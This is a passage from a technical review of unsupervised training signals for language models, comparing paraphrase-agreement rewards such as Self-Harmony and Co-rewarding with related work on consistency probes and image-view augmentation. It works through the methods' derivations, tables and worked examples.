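In this calculation, the slow teacher only delays the growth of the shared lean, and the cosine schedule extends the delay beyond the end of the run. But a lag slows fast feedback much more than slow feedback. When there are many questions, the shared lean grows quickly and individual questions settle slowly, so a slow teacher holds back the dangerous lean more than the protective settling. If most questions settle before the lean becomes large, the slow teacher could prevent that growth instead of only delaying it. A longer run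 with $\alpha$ held at 0.99, so that the teacher doesn't freeze, would help to distinguish delay from prevention.

Some methods use a lagged copy for purposes other than supplying the final answer. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning that helps it predict the next token of a text better than a slowly updated copy does without reasoning. The paper argues that a frozen copy would become too weak a comparison, and that a copy with no lag would match the model so closely that it would encourage degenerate strategies. *LoopRPT* (2026) trains models that process each token in repeated passes and can stop early. Without a teacher, the model learned to stop too soon and its accuracy collapsed, though that run also lacked the distance penalty. A frozen teacher prevented the worst of these problems, and a moving-average teacher worked best.

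Evidence from token-level self-distillation, where the student imitates the teacher's token probabilities, is mixed. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found that a moving-average teacher worked better than a frozen one, while *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found the reverse. In the second paper, a teacher whose weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step became more confident along with the student, and responses grew shorter and less accurate. That update rate is five times the highest used in Co-rewarding-II, so the result does not rule out a slower average, but it shows that a moving average can still feed a model's overconfidence back to it.

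## When does agreement across phrasings point to the right answer?

Rewarding agreement between two wordings of a question relies on two premises. The first is that the right answer depends only on the question's meaning, so a model that can solve the question should still solve it after a rewording. The second is that many errors depend on the wording, so a rewording should change them. If both hold, an answer that stays the same after a rewording is more likely to be right than one that changes.

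*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a theorem and a rule for choosing pseudo-labels. The rule beat plain voting in almost all of the paper's experiments. But measurements on other models only partly support the premises, and an error that both wordings share passes the agreement test as easily as the right answer does.

### A rule that favours answers found under both wordings

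Self-Harmony trains a model on the test questions without their answers, as TTRL does. The model first answers the original question. In a separate response, it rewrites the question, for example as a story or a programming task, and solves the rewritten version. On most benchmarks, it produces 16 responses of each kind.

Let $p_0(a)$ be the share of responses to the original question that end in answer $a$, and $p_1(a)$ the share for the rewritten version. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of the two, which is 0 if either share is 0:

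$$\frac{2}{1/p_0(a) + 1/p_1(a)}$$

Unlike label swapping, which gives each wording its own label, this rule gives both wordings the same label. A response to either wording earns the reward if it matches that label. For rewritten questions, the reward is lower if the response breaks the required format, and it also depends on how much the answers to the two versions differ. Wang and colleagues intend this last factor to encourage rewordings that challenge the model, but their formula as printed lowers the reward when the answers differ more.

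The rule helps most when the two wordings produce different errors. Suppose again that the model's usual mistake on Sam's problem is 9 in the original wording and 18 in the paraphrase:

| Answer | Share on the original | Share on the paraphrase | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (wrong) | 70% | 0% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 18 (wrong) | 0% | 70% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 6 (right) | 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

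Adding up the votes selects a wrong answer, but the harmonic mean selects 6. With 16 responses to each wording, 6 wins if it appears at least once in both groups, which happens 99% of the time.

The harmonic mean splits into two parts:

$$\frac{2p_0p_1}{p_0+p_1} = \frac{1}{2}\left[(p_0+p_1) - \frac{(p_0-p_1)^2}{p_0+p_1}\right]$$

The rule takes an answer's total support and subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the wordings. For the answer 9, support and penalty are both 0.7, so the result is zero. The answer 6 has no penalty, so it keeps all its support.

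### The theorem behind the rule

Wang and colleagues start from what they call the view-invariance assumption. If $x$ and $x'$ are two wordings with the same meaning, the correct answer $C$ has about the same probability under both, $p(C \mid x) = p(C \mid x')$, while the probabilities of wrong answers vary. They then score each candidate answer by

$$J_\lambda(a) = I(Z_a; A) - \lambda\, I(Z_a; X)$$

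Here $A$ is the model's answer, $X$ is the wording it received, and $Z_a$ is 1 if the answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. The objective adapts Infomax, a principle that favours representations carrying as much information as possible. The penalty $I(Z_a; X)$ is large if knowing the wording helps predict whether the model will answer $a$. Knowing the wording helps a great deal for 9 and not at all for 6.

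The other term contains no information about which answer is correct, although Wang and colleagues describe it as rewarding accuracy. Because $A$ determines $Z_a$, the term equals the entropy of $Z_a$, which depends only on how often the model gives the answer $a$. If the average probability of $a$ is below one half, the term rises as the model gives that answer more often. The argument is connected to correctness only by the assumption that right answers are the stable ones.

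The theorem sets $\lambda = 2$ and has three conditions. Every answer's average probability must be below one half, the best-scoring answer must have some support under both wordings, and both wordings must count equally. A second-order approximation leads to the harmonic mean. Setting $\lambda = 0$ would give ordinary voting over both groups, and $\lambda = 1$ would give the geometric mean, so $\lambda$ controls how heavily the rule penalizes disagreement. The derivation does not explain why $\lambda$ should be 2.

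The proof also has a gap. Near the end, it replaces the entropy of an answer's average probability with the average probability itself, because the two rise together. This keeps the answers in the same order on that term, but changes the term's weight relative to the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 65% under one wording and 15% under the other, the right answer has 20% under both, and the remaining responses are scattered over many other answers. The assumption and all three conditions hold. The objective is higher for the right answer, 0.50 against 0.40, but the harmonic mean is higher for the wrong one, 0.24 against 0.20. The harmonic mean is therefore a reasonable rule with a similar aim, but it doesn't follow from the objective.

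The condition on average probability excludes easy questions, which majority voting can solve. It also excludes questions on which both wordings lead to the same wrong answer most of the time, and voting gets those wrong. Wang and colleagues say that it excludes only the easy ones.

### What Self-Harmony achieved

The experiments cover five models and six benchmarks, with a separate training run for each combination. The competing methods received the same number of rollouts. For label swapping, a model of the same size as the one in training wrote the paraphrases, instead of the larger Qwen3-32B. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, GSM8K and AMC, in that order:

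| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Swapped votes | Self-Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 42.7 / 65.6 / 26.5 | 64.6 / 83.8 / 37.7 | 64.7 / 86.6 / 39.8 | 69.6 / 87.5 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 60.2 / 55.7 / 34.9 | 75.8 / 93.4 / 49.3 | 76.5 / 93.5 / 47.0 | 78.5 / 94.3 / 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 66.8 / 84.8 / 45.8 | 79.0 / 94.0 / 59.0 | 78.9 / 94.8 / 51.8 | 80.0 / 95.5 / 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.8 / 16.7 / 19.3 | 46.4 / 86.0 / 20.5 | 55.2 / 89.1 / 25.3 | 55.4 / 89.6 / 25.3 |
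| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.5 / 60.5 / 20.5 | 46.7 / 88.8 / 21.5 | 48.0 / 89.5 / 17.8 | 50.4 / 91.6 / 26.5 |

Across all six benchmarks, Self-Harmony came first among the methods without known answers in 28 of 30 combinations, including three ties. The comparison is strict because it uses Self-Harmony's scores from the last training step but the peak score of any competitor that declined badly. Self-Harmony's average lead over plain voting is 4.3 points on MATH500 and about 2.5 on each of the other two tests in the table. Most of this lead comes from the weaker models. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the leads are 1.0, 1.5 and 0.0 points. In the ablation, the selection rule accounts for only about a point on MATH500.

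The jump from 16.7% to 89.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K is weak evidence that the model got better at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues measured 65.7% for the same model before training, so the low starting score probably reflects how it formatted its answers.

On medium-difficulty MATH500 problems, the pseudo-labels were also more accurate than with plain voting or label swapping, with about 80 to 85% correct once training had settled. Wang and colleagues also looked separately at problems where more than half of the untrained model's votes went to a wrong answer. On these, 79.7% of Self-Harmony's labels were correct, compared with 65.6% for plain voting.

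This looks like evidence that the rule can overturn confident errors, but it is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's tests. Without training, plain voting over 32 rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 75.8% of the problems in the confident-and-wrong group. If the group matched its description, that figure would be close to zero. The group apparently contains many problems that the model usually gets right.

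### How much agreement proves

Suppose a model gets a share $q$ of questions right. When someone rewords a question, the model repeats a right answer with probability $r$ and a wrong answer with probability $w$. Among the answers that stay the same, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{same})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r}{w}$$

Agreement across phrasings is evidence that an answer is correct whenever $r$, the chance that a right answer stays the same, is larger than $w$, the chance that a wrong one does. How far to trust it also depends on $q$, the share of questions the model gets right. With $r = 0.8$ and $w = 0.4$, a model that gets 80% of questions right will be right in 89% of the cases where its answer stays the same. A model that gets only 20% right will be right in 33% of such cases.

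Wang and colleagues compared the answers several models gave to original and rewritten questions, and found that right answers stayed the same significantly more often than wrong ones. That supports $r > w$, which is weaker than the assumption in their theorem.

A larger study gives a better idea of the sizes involved. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question. They removed randomness from the sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer. An automatic check discarded paraphrases that altered the meaning, and human annotators agreed with it in 92 to 98% of cases. These are results for GSM8K:

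| Model | Right on the original (%) | Of those, right on every wording (%) | Of the rest, wrong on every wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7 | 35.9 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 65.3 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.2 | 72.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

Correct answers often change when a question is rephrased. GPT-4.1 fails on at least one paraphrase for about a quarter of the questions it originally got right, though some of these failures may come from faulty paraphrases.

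Wrong answers are less sensitive to rewording than the argument requires. For Qwen3-4B, nearly half of the original failures persist under every wording. The share is higher for the stronger models, perhaps because their remaining errors are misunderstandings rather than slips. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since rewording can't fix them.

Dividing the third column by the fourth gives a ratio between 1.1 and 1.4. The true value of $r/w$ for agreement across all wordings is higher, because a model can be wrong every time without repeating the same wrong answer. The table doesn't show how much higher.

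A majority vote across the wordings is less strict than requiring unanimity. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it overturned 3.2% of the right answers and corrected 30.3% of the wrong ones. But for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it overturned 31.9% of the right answers and corrected only 3.6% of the others. A model that barely remembers a fact may recall it under one wording but not another, so rewording the question can lose a right answer.

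Training on agreement also makes agreement less informative. Wang and colleagues found that the harmonic mean chose better labels than adding up votes did early in training, but as the model grew more confident, the two rules came to choose the same labels. They interpret this as a sign of stability. However, the reward strengthens whichever answer wins, including wrong ones, so $w$ rises along with $r$. Once the model repeats every answer regardless of wording, the ratio is 1 and agreement no longer indicates whether an answer is correct.

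### Errors that survive rewording

If a model answers both wordings correctly, its answers must agree, so invariance is necessary for a model to be reliably correct. It isn't sufficient, because a model can make the same error on both wordings, and any rule based only on agreement will accept that error. For example, if 70% of the responses to each version of Sam's problem end in 9 and the rest in 6, the harmonic mean selects 9, just as label swapping does.

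*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) describes this problem when the question is asked in only one wording. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Sampling more responses to the same question will rarely expose such an error. Paraphrasing the question can expose it only if the error depends on the wording.

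Two wrong answers can also agree by chance. If a model picks wrong options at random on a four-option question, two wrong picks match a third of the time. This may be one reason Self-Harmony gained little on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 33.4% to 38.1%, while plain voting reached 39.3%.

The most extreme shared error is giving 0 as the answer to every question, and the harmonic mean can favour it more than ordinary voting does. Suppose eight of 16 responses to a hard question are right, none of the 16 responses to its paraphrase are right, and the answer 0 appears once in each group. Adding up the votes from both groups selects the right answer by eight to two. The harmonic mean selects 0, because the right answer never appears under the second wording.

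Wang and colleagues report no training failures in any of their 30 combinations, so this danger did not appear at that scale. But AIME and AMC together have only 113 problems, and He and colleagues found that plain voting was also stable on sets of about that size.

### Timbre: when right answers vary too

*TIMBRE* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the harmonic rule to models that read both images and text, and drops the assumption that right answers are invariant. Changing a diagram's brightness or adding noise can hide the detail a question asks about, which makes the right answer less likely even though the question still means the same.

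Their method creates four views of each question by combining the original or an altered image with direct solving or rewriting. View $v$ has a weight $w_v$, and $p_v(a)$ is the share of its responses that end in answer $a$, with a small correction so that no share is zero. The method then looks for a compromise distribution $z$ that is close to all four views:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_v w_v \sum_a \frac{(z(a)-p_v(a))^2}{p_v(a)}$$

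The inner sum is the $\chi^2$ divergence, which heavily penalizes giving much weight to an answer that some view hardly supports. The unique solution is proportional to the weighted harmonic mean, $H_w(a) = \left(\sum_v w_v/p_v(a)\right)^{-1}$. Unlike the theorem for Self-Harmony, this result is exact and needs no assumption about correct answers. But it proves only that the harmonic mean is a particular kind of compromise, not that the compromise is likely to be correct.

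To find out when the rule helps, Lyu and colleagues write the score as $H_w(a) = m_a/(1+\Gamma_a)$, where $m_a$ is the answer's weighted average share and $\Gamma_a$ measures how much that share varies between views. The right answer $C$ then beats a wrong answer $B$ exactly when

$$\Gamma_B > \frac{m_B}{m_C}(1+\Gamma_C) - 1$$

With two equally weighted views, this can go either way:

| Right answer's shares | Wrong answer's shares | Highest average | Highest harmonic mean |
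|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20% | 60%, 10% | wrong (0.35 to 0.30) | right (0.27 to 0.17) |
| 60%, 10% | 30%, 30% | right (0.35 to 0.30) | wrong (0.30 to 0.17) |
| 30%, 30% | 45%, 45% | wrong (0.45 to 0.30) | wrong (0.45 to 0.30) |

The rule corrects the average if the wrong answer varies much more than the right one, and replaces a correct choice with a wrong one if the right answer varies much more. If neither varies, it makes no difference. Its effect therefore depends on which answer is more stable, and it can help even when the right answer is not perfectly stable.

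Timbre tries to limit the damage from bad views by adjusting their weights. If altering the images changes the pseudo-label's share a lot on average across a batch, views with altered images count for less in the next step. The same rule applies to rewritten questions. But a large change can also mean that the altered view is correcting an error, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish such a correction from the effect of a bad view.

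The experiments compared Timbre with its main competitor, TTRV, which rewards answers according to how often they occur, using three Qwen3-VL models and six benchmarks. Timbre did better in 16 of 18 comparisons on the questions used for training and in 17 of 18 on new questions, but its average leads were small, at 0.9 and 1.1 points respectively. On new questions, the untrained model beat Timbre in five of the 18 cases, including all three on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems.

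In an ablation with the 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the harmonic mean with a weighted average lowered scores by 1.0 point on each of two benchmarks for the training questions, but by only 0.1 on new questions. The harmonic mean may therefore help the model label the training questions without making it noticeably better at others. Lyu and colleagues say that their method reduces the risk of reinforcing a wrong consensus but does not remove it.

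### An older debate about consistency and truth

Researchers had already argued over whether consistency can identify truth, in work on reading a model's knowledge from its internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the model's activations for the two statements and outputs probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that they are true. Training uses no labels and minimises

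$$\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the useless solution of answering 0.5 to everything, much as the vision methods guard against collapse. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would be this consistent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Take a feature $h$ that is 1 if the question contains an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. The first term of the loss is then $[h - h]^2 = 0$. The second is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, although the probe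 has nothing to do with truth. A second theorem shows that for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss as the original.

These proofs show that useless solutions exist, but training might not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many CCS probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. CCS also mostly agreed with a standard method that looks for the largest variation in the data and ignores consistency. The probes seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent, with little contribution from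 the consistency requirement.

CCS first removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be truth either.

The same argument applies to paraphrases. Any procedure that depends only on a question's content gives the same answer to every faithful paraphrase. Two wrong procedures that do this are adding up all the numbers in Sam's problem and always ignoring the pay Sam loses on missed days. Which procedure a model follows depends on what it has already learned, not on the invariance requirement.

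Farquhar and colleagues doubt that further consistency requirements would solve the problem. A capable model can represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and someone's mistaken beliefs may be just as consistent as the truth. Adding paraphrases would catch more errors that depend on wording, but not a widespread misconception.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* accepts that logical consistency is not enough, and offers its requirement that labels predict one another as the answer to this criticism. The idea is that a set of labels should reflect a single concept that the model understands. On three tasks of judging whether statements are correct or which response is better, the method, called internal coherence maximization, came close to training on reliable labels or beat training on crowdsourced ones:

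| Task | CCS (%) | Internal coherence maximization (%) | Training on external labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of GSM8K solutions | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

CCS trains only a small probe, while the other two columns come from fine-tuning the language model, so the gap is not due to the new requirement alone. The method also still depends on its logical checks, because without them it almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label.

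The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. In a test where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model linked the sun to quality. It is more worrying when the model has learned the intended concept but a different one is more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this with political statements. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

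These results suggest that the argument about paraphrases also depends on an unstated premise, that the right answer is already more prominent in the model than any equally stable error. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states a similar condition formally. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the model assigns to all its answers, and proves that raising coherence improves a model if the pretrained model is a good approximation of the process that generated the data. The paper therefore calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised, since the knowledge that makes agreement useful comes from pretraining. The condition is plausible for school mathematics, where pretraining data contains many worked solutions. It is hardest to check on unsolved problems, where a reward without an answer key would be most useful.

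## Do paraphrases work as views the way image augmentations do?

Paraphrases work as views, but less well than image crops. Agreement between two wordings is informative only if the rewording changes the model's errors without changing the correct answer. A paraphrase usually keeps the numbers and logic that cause many errors, and it sometimes changes the answer. A language model also has to write each paraphrase, whereas in vision a program can make thousands of crops of each picture, and researchers can set how strongly it distorts the colours. Published checks leave it unclear how many paraphrases are faulty.

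### What a good pair of views shares

*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020) argues that two views should share the information the task needs and as little else as possible. It calls this the InfoMin principle. With $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its label and $I$ for mutual information, the ideal views $v_1$ and $v_2$ solve

$$\min I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

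The constraint requires each view to contain as much information about the label as the whole image does. Minimising $I(v_1; v_2)$ removes everything else the views share, such as matching colours, which a network could use as a shortcut. In the paper's experiments, many common ways of making views worked best when the views shared an intermediate amount of information. Stronger augmentation can move views toward this optimum, but the optimum depends on the task.

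For a mathematics question, $y$ is the answer. Taken literally, the principle implies that the ideal partner for Sam's problem is an unrelated problem, perhaps about a triangle, whose answer is also 6. A model would rarely make the same mistake on both, so agreement between its answers would be strong evidence that they are correct. But choosing such a partner requires already knowing the answer. A rewriter can produce a paraphrase without knowing the answer because it keeps the mathematics the same, but the shared mathematics also leads a model to make many of the same errors on both wordings.

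*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data and the training, a representation learned from augmented images captures their content and drops their style. Content here means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, and style means whatever they may change.

Under this definition, content is whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it is important. If no augmentation changed a picture's colours, colour would count as content. Every faithful paraphrase of Sam's problem keeps the numbers 20, 60, 30 and 660, so a model that habitually divides 660 by 60 can be as consistent across paraphrases as one that uses the correct method. The guarantee also concerns representations, so it does not cover a reward that only compares final answers.

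### Crops and paraphrases compared

| | Crop or colour change | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few operations on pixel values | A language model writes a new text |
| Supply | New views each time the picture comes up | One per question for the whole run in Co-rewarding-I, 16 new ones per question and step on most benchmarks in Self-Harmony |
| Control | Numerical settings, such as the strength of colour distortion | Written instructions, which the rewriter may not follow |
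| Main risk | The crop misses the object | The new question has a different answer |

A bad view does more harm when there are fewer views. BYOL makes 1,000 passes through its training images and draws two new views of each image per pass, for 2,000 in total. A crop that shows only grass does little damage because the next pair will be different. Co-rewarding-I goes through the MATH problems three or four times with the same paraphrases, so a faulty paraphrase produces a misleading label on every pass.

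Paraphrasing also gives researchers less control over the size of the change than image augmentation does. Chen and colleagues could raise SimCLR's colour distortion in measured steps and observe the effect. Wang and colleagues give their rewriting model a list of eight strategies, including telling a story, adding irrelevant details and working backwards from the result. The prompt forbids copying five or more consecutive words and requires the logic, numbers and answer to stay the same, but how far each rewrite departs from the original depends on the model.

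### One question, three rewrites

If Sam misses $d$ days, his pay is $60(20-d) - 30d = 660$, so $d = 6$. The faithful rewrite below is a shortened version of the one Qwen3-32B wrote for Co-rewarding-I. The other two rewrites are made up.

| Rewrite | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A contractor earns \$60 for each day on schedule and pays a \$30 fine for each day of delay. After 20 days the total is \$660. How many days of delay were there? | 6 |
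| Near-copy | Sam has a 20-day job. He earns \$60 per day worked, loses \$30 per day missed and receives \$660. How many days did he miss? | 6 |
| Altered | A contractor earns \$60 for each day on schedule and \$30 less for each day of delay. After 20 days the total is \$660. How many days of delay were there? | 18 |

A paraphrase that nearly copies the original question is safe but almost useless, because the two votes amount to sixteen samples of one question. In InfoMin terms, the views share too much information.

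The altered version reads just as naturally as the faithful one, but a delayed day now earns \$30 instead of costing \$30. The equation becomes $60(20-d) + 30d = 660$, and the answer is 18. Suppose that six of the model's eight rollouts solve each version correctly, and that the other two confuse it with the other version. After the labels swap, the original question has the label 18. Its two wrong rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and its six correct ones get −0.58. Plain voting would have rewarded the correct answer to both questions. (If all sixteen rollouts were correct, none would match its label, and the pair would have no effect.)

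Both faults occur in practice. Wang and colleagues list some of Self-Harmony's bad rewrites, including a geometry problem that the model copied word for word. Another problem is to find the minimum of the sum of four positive numbers times the sum of their reciprocals, which is 16. The rewrite calls the first sum $S$ but replaces the second with $\frac{1}{S}$, so the product is always 1. A third rewrite turns a multiple-choice question about quantum mechanics into a scene from a play and leaves out the options.

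Changing the answer does no harm if the views only need to share a method. In *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models*, Zhou, Jain and colleagues (2025) have a model write 20 similar questions for each original, usually with different answers. They keep the questions on which at least nine of ten sampled answers agree. The model then writes Python programs to solve these questions and is trained to produce the programs that pass several quality checks. Changing Sam's daily wage to \$80 would be fine here, because the same program applies. Zhou and colleagues report gains of 2% to 20% on several reasoning benchmarks. Their method needs no answers to the questions it trains on, but it needs 493 worked examples to start.

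### What counted as a successful rewrite

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of rewriter matters for Co-rewarding-I. Three models of different sizes paraphrased the 7,500 MATH problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base then trained on each set. The scores are percentage accuracy on MATH500, GSM8K and AMC, in that order:

| Rewriter | Paraphrases obtained | "Success rate" (%) | Scores after training |
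|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 | 99.97 | 81.2 / 93.7 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 | 99.69 | 79.2 / 92.7 / 51.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 | 27.47 | 78.2 / 87.4 / 49.3 |
| None (plain voting on the originals) | – | – | 79.8 / 89.8 / 49.1 |

Zhang and colleagues treat a success rate of 99.97% as a sign that large models preserve the mathematics. But in their account of the test, they don't define success or describe any check that the answers stayed the same. They prompt the rewriter to put its text between fixed markers, so the rate may only be the share of outputs that a program could extract, a test that the altered version of Sam's problem would pass.

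The training results don't show how much faithfulness matters either. With Qwen3-1.7B as the rewriter, Co-rewarding-I did worse than plain voting on MATH500 and GSM8K, but it also had less than a third of the training questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this loss of data. Training on the same 2,060 questions with paraphrases by Qwen3-32B would have separated the effect of less faithful paraphrases from the effect of less data.

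The comparison between the two larger rewriters is cleaner, because they produced almost the same number of paraphrases. Replacing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B lowered the score by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 1.0 on GSM8K, and raised it by 0.3 on AMC. With a rewriter no larger than the model being trained, Co-rewarding-I still beat plain voting on GSM8K and AMC but scored slightly lower on MATH500. Part of its advantage on MATH500 may therefore depend on having a larger model write the paraphrases.

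Wang and colleagues found Self-Harmony less sensitive to the rewriter. They varied the rewriter's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and trained three models on questions where a clear majority of the initial votes was already correct. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on these questions rose from 89.1% to 97.9% with the smallest rewriter and to 99.1% with the largest. This is an easy test, though, because plain voting also picks the right label on these questions. Faulty rewrites could do more damage where the correct answer has only weak support.

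### Were the MATH paraphrases more varied?

To support their suspicion that Co-rewarding-I collapsed on DAPO-14k because the paraphrases were too similar to their originals, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, score both on three qualities:

| Change from original to paraphrase | MATH | DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| Richness of the background story | +4.91% | +4.65% |
| Complexity of the vocabulary | +4.79% | +1.95% |
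| Complexity of the sentences | +9.05% | +4.19% |

The MATH paraphrases changed more on all three, but the difference in background is tiny. These scores measure how much richer or more complex the text became, not how different it is from the original. A paraphrase could replace every word and move the story from a bakery to a shipyard without becoming more complex.

The reward's usefulness depends on whether the model makes different mistakes on the two wordings. To measure this, one could take the problems where both majority answers are wrong and count how often the two answers match. A higher match rate on DAPO-14k than on MATH would support the explanation. Without that measurement, difficulty alone might account for the collapse, since DAPO-14k is also the harder collection.

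### Does Self-Harmony's diversity term encourage variety?

Self-Harmony tries to improve its paraphrases during training. A response that rewrites and solves a question earns

$$R(y') = (1 - w_f P_{\text{format}})\,(1 - w_d P_{\text{div}})\;\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y') = \hat{a}]$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the pseudo-label that the harmonic-mean rule selects, $P_{\text{format}}$ penalises responses with the wrong structure, and the weights $w_f$ and $w_d$ are usually 0.1. $P_{\text{div}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answer distributions for the original and rewritten questions. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

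Wang and colleagues call this a diversity reward, but the printed formula gives a higher reward to rewordings that leave the answers unchanged. Suppose again that 70% of the answers to the original Sam problem are 9, 70% of the answers to the paraphrase are 18, and the rest in both cases are 6, which is correct. The divergence is 0.7, so a correct response to this useful paraphrase gets a reward of $1 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.93$. A correct response to a near-copy that produces the same answers as the original gets the full 1.

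Reversing the sign would create another problem. Rewrites that change the question also change the answers, so a bonus for divergent answers could favour them. Requiring the response to match the pseudo-label reduces this risk but does not remove it. Measuring differences in wording instead would avoid the conflict, because that measure would not depend on the answers.

The sign may hardly matter in practice. If the program calculates the divergence from all the answers to the two versions, it multiplies the reward of every rewarded response to the rewritten question by the same factor. GRPO cancels this factor when it rescales rewards within that group. If two of eight responses are rewarded, each of those two gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is 1 or 0.93.

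The experiments are compatible with this reading. Removing the diversity term lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.9 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, a difference of fewer than five of the 500 problems in each case. Wang and colleagues report that performance stayed stable when they varied the term's weight from 0.2 to 1.0. They interpret this as robustness, but performance would also stay stable if the term had no effect.

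### How far accuracy falls after a rewrite

To check that Self-Harmony's rewrites preserve meaning, Wang and colleagues gave original and rewritten GSM8K problems to two stronger models from outside the training:

| | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 4 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Right on the rewrite | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Same answer to both | 88.7 | 88.6 |

They conclude that the rewriter reliably preserves the problems. An accuracy drop of 11 points on school-level word problems suggests a less comfortable conclusion. Either about one rewrite in nine is faulty, or strong models fail on about one faithful rewrite in nine, or the truth is some mixture of the two. The nearly identical drops point toward faulty rewrites, since two separately developed models are unlikely to be fragile to exactly the same degree. Counting the rewrites on which both models gave the same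 new answer would be a better test. (Wang and colleagues say that they sampled 200 problems, but the percentages fit about 130 scored problems per model.)

Some of the drop could still be real sensitivity to wording. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got at least one checked paraphrase wrong for about a quarter of the GSM8K problems it had solved. That figure is larger partly because each problem had several paraphrases, which gave the model more chances to fail. All three models are now well behind the strongest ones, which may be less sensitive to wording.

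If one rewrite in nine is faulty, Self-Harmony can tolerate the errors better than Co-rewarding-I. Each of Self-Harmony's 16 responses contains its own rewrite, so on average about two would answer a different question, and the right answer would keep most of its support. Co-rewarding-I uses a single fixed paraphrase per question, so the same fault rate would give one question in nine an unreliable label for the whole run.

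### Using a change only where it is safe

Work on models that read images offers a way to handle changes that usually, but not always, preserve the answer. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConsistRoll, which trains a model on geometry and logic questions with both the original image and a rotated copy. Rotating a triangle doesn't change its angles, but it can change which corner is on the left, so a filter excludes questions from rotation if their text contains words such as "left", "top" or "clockwise". About 7,000 of the 8,082 training questions pass the filter, and the others keep an ordinary reward for correct answers to the original image.

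A text filter would miss some cases, such as a puzzle whose picture contains the number 61, which reads as 19 when upside down.

For the questions that pass, the model gives two responses to the original and two to the rotated image. ConsistRoll pairs them up, and response $i$ to view $v$ earns

$$r_{v,i} = \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_{v,i}) = a] + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_{0,i}) = \mathrm{ans}(y_{1,i}) = a]$$

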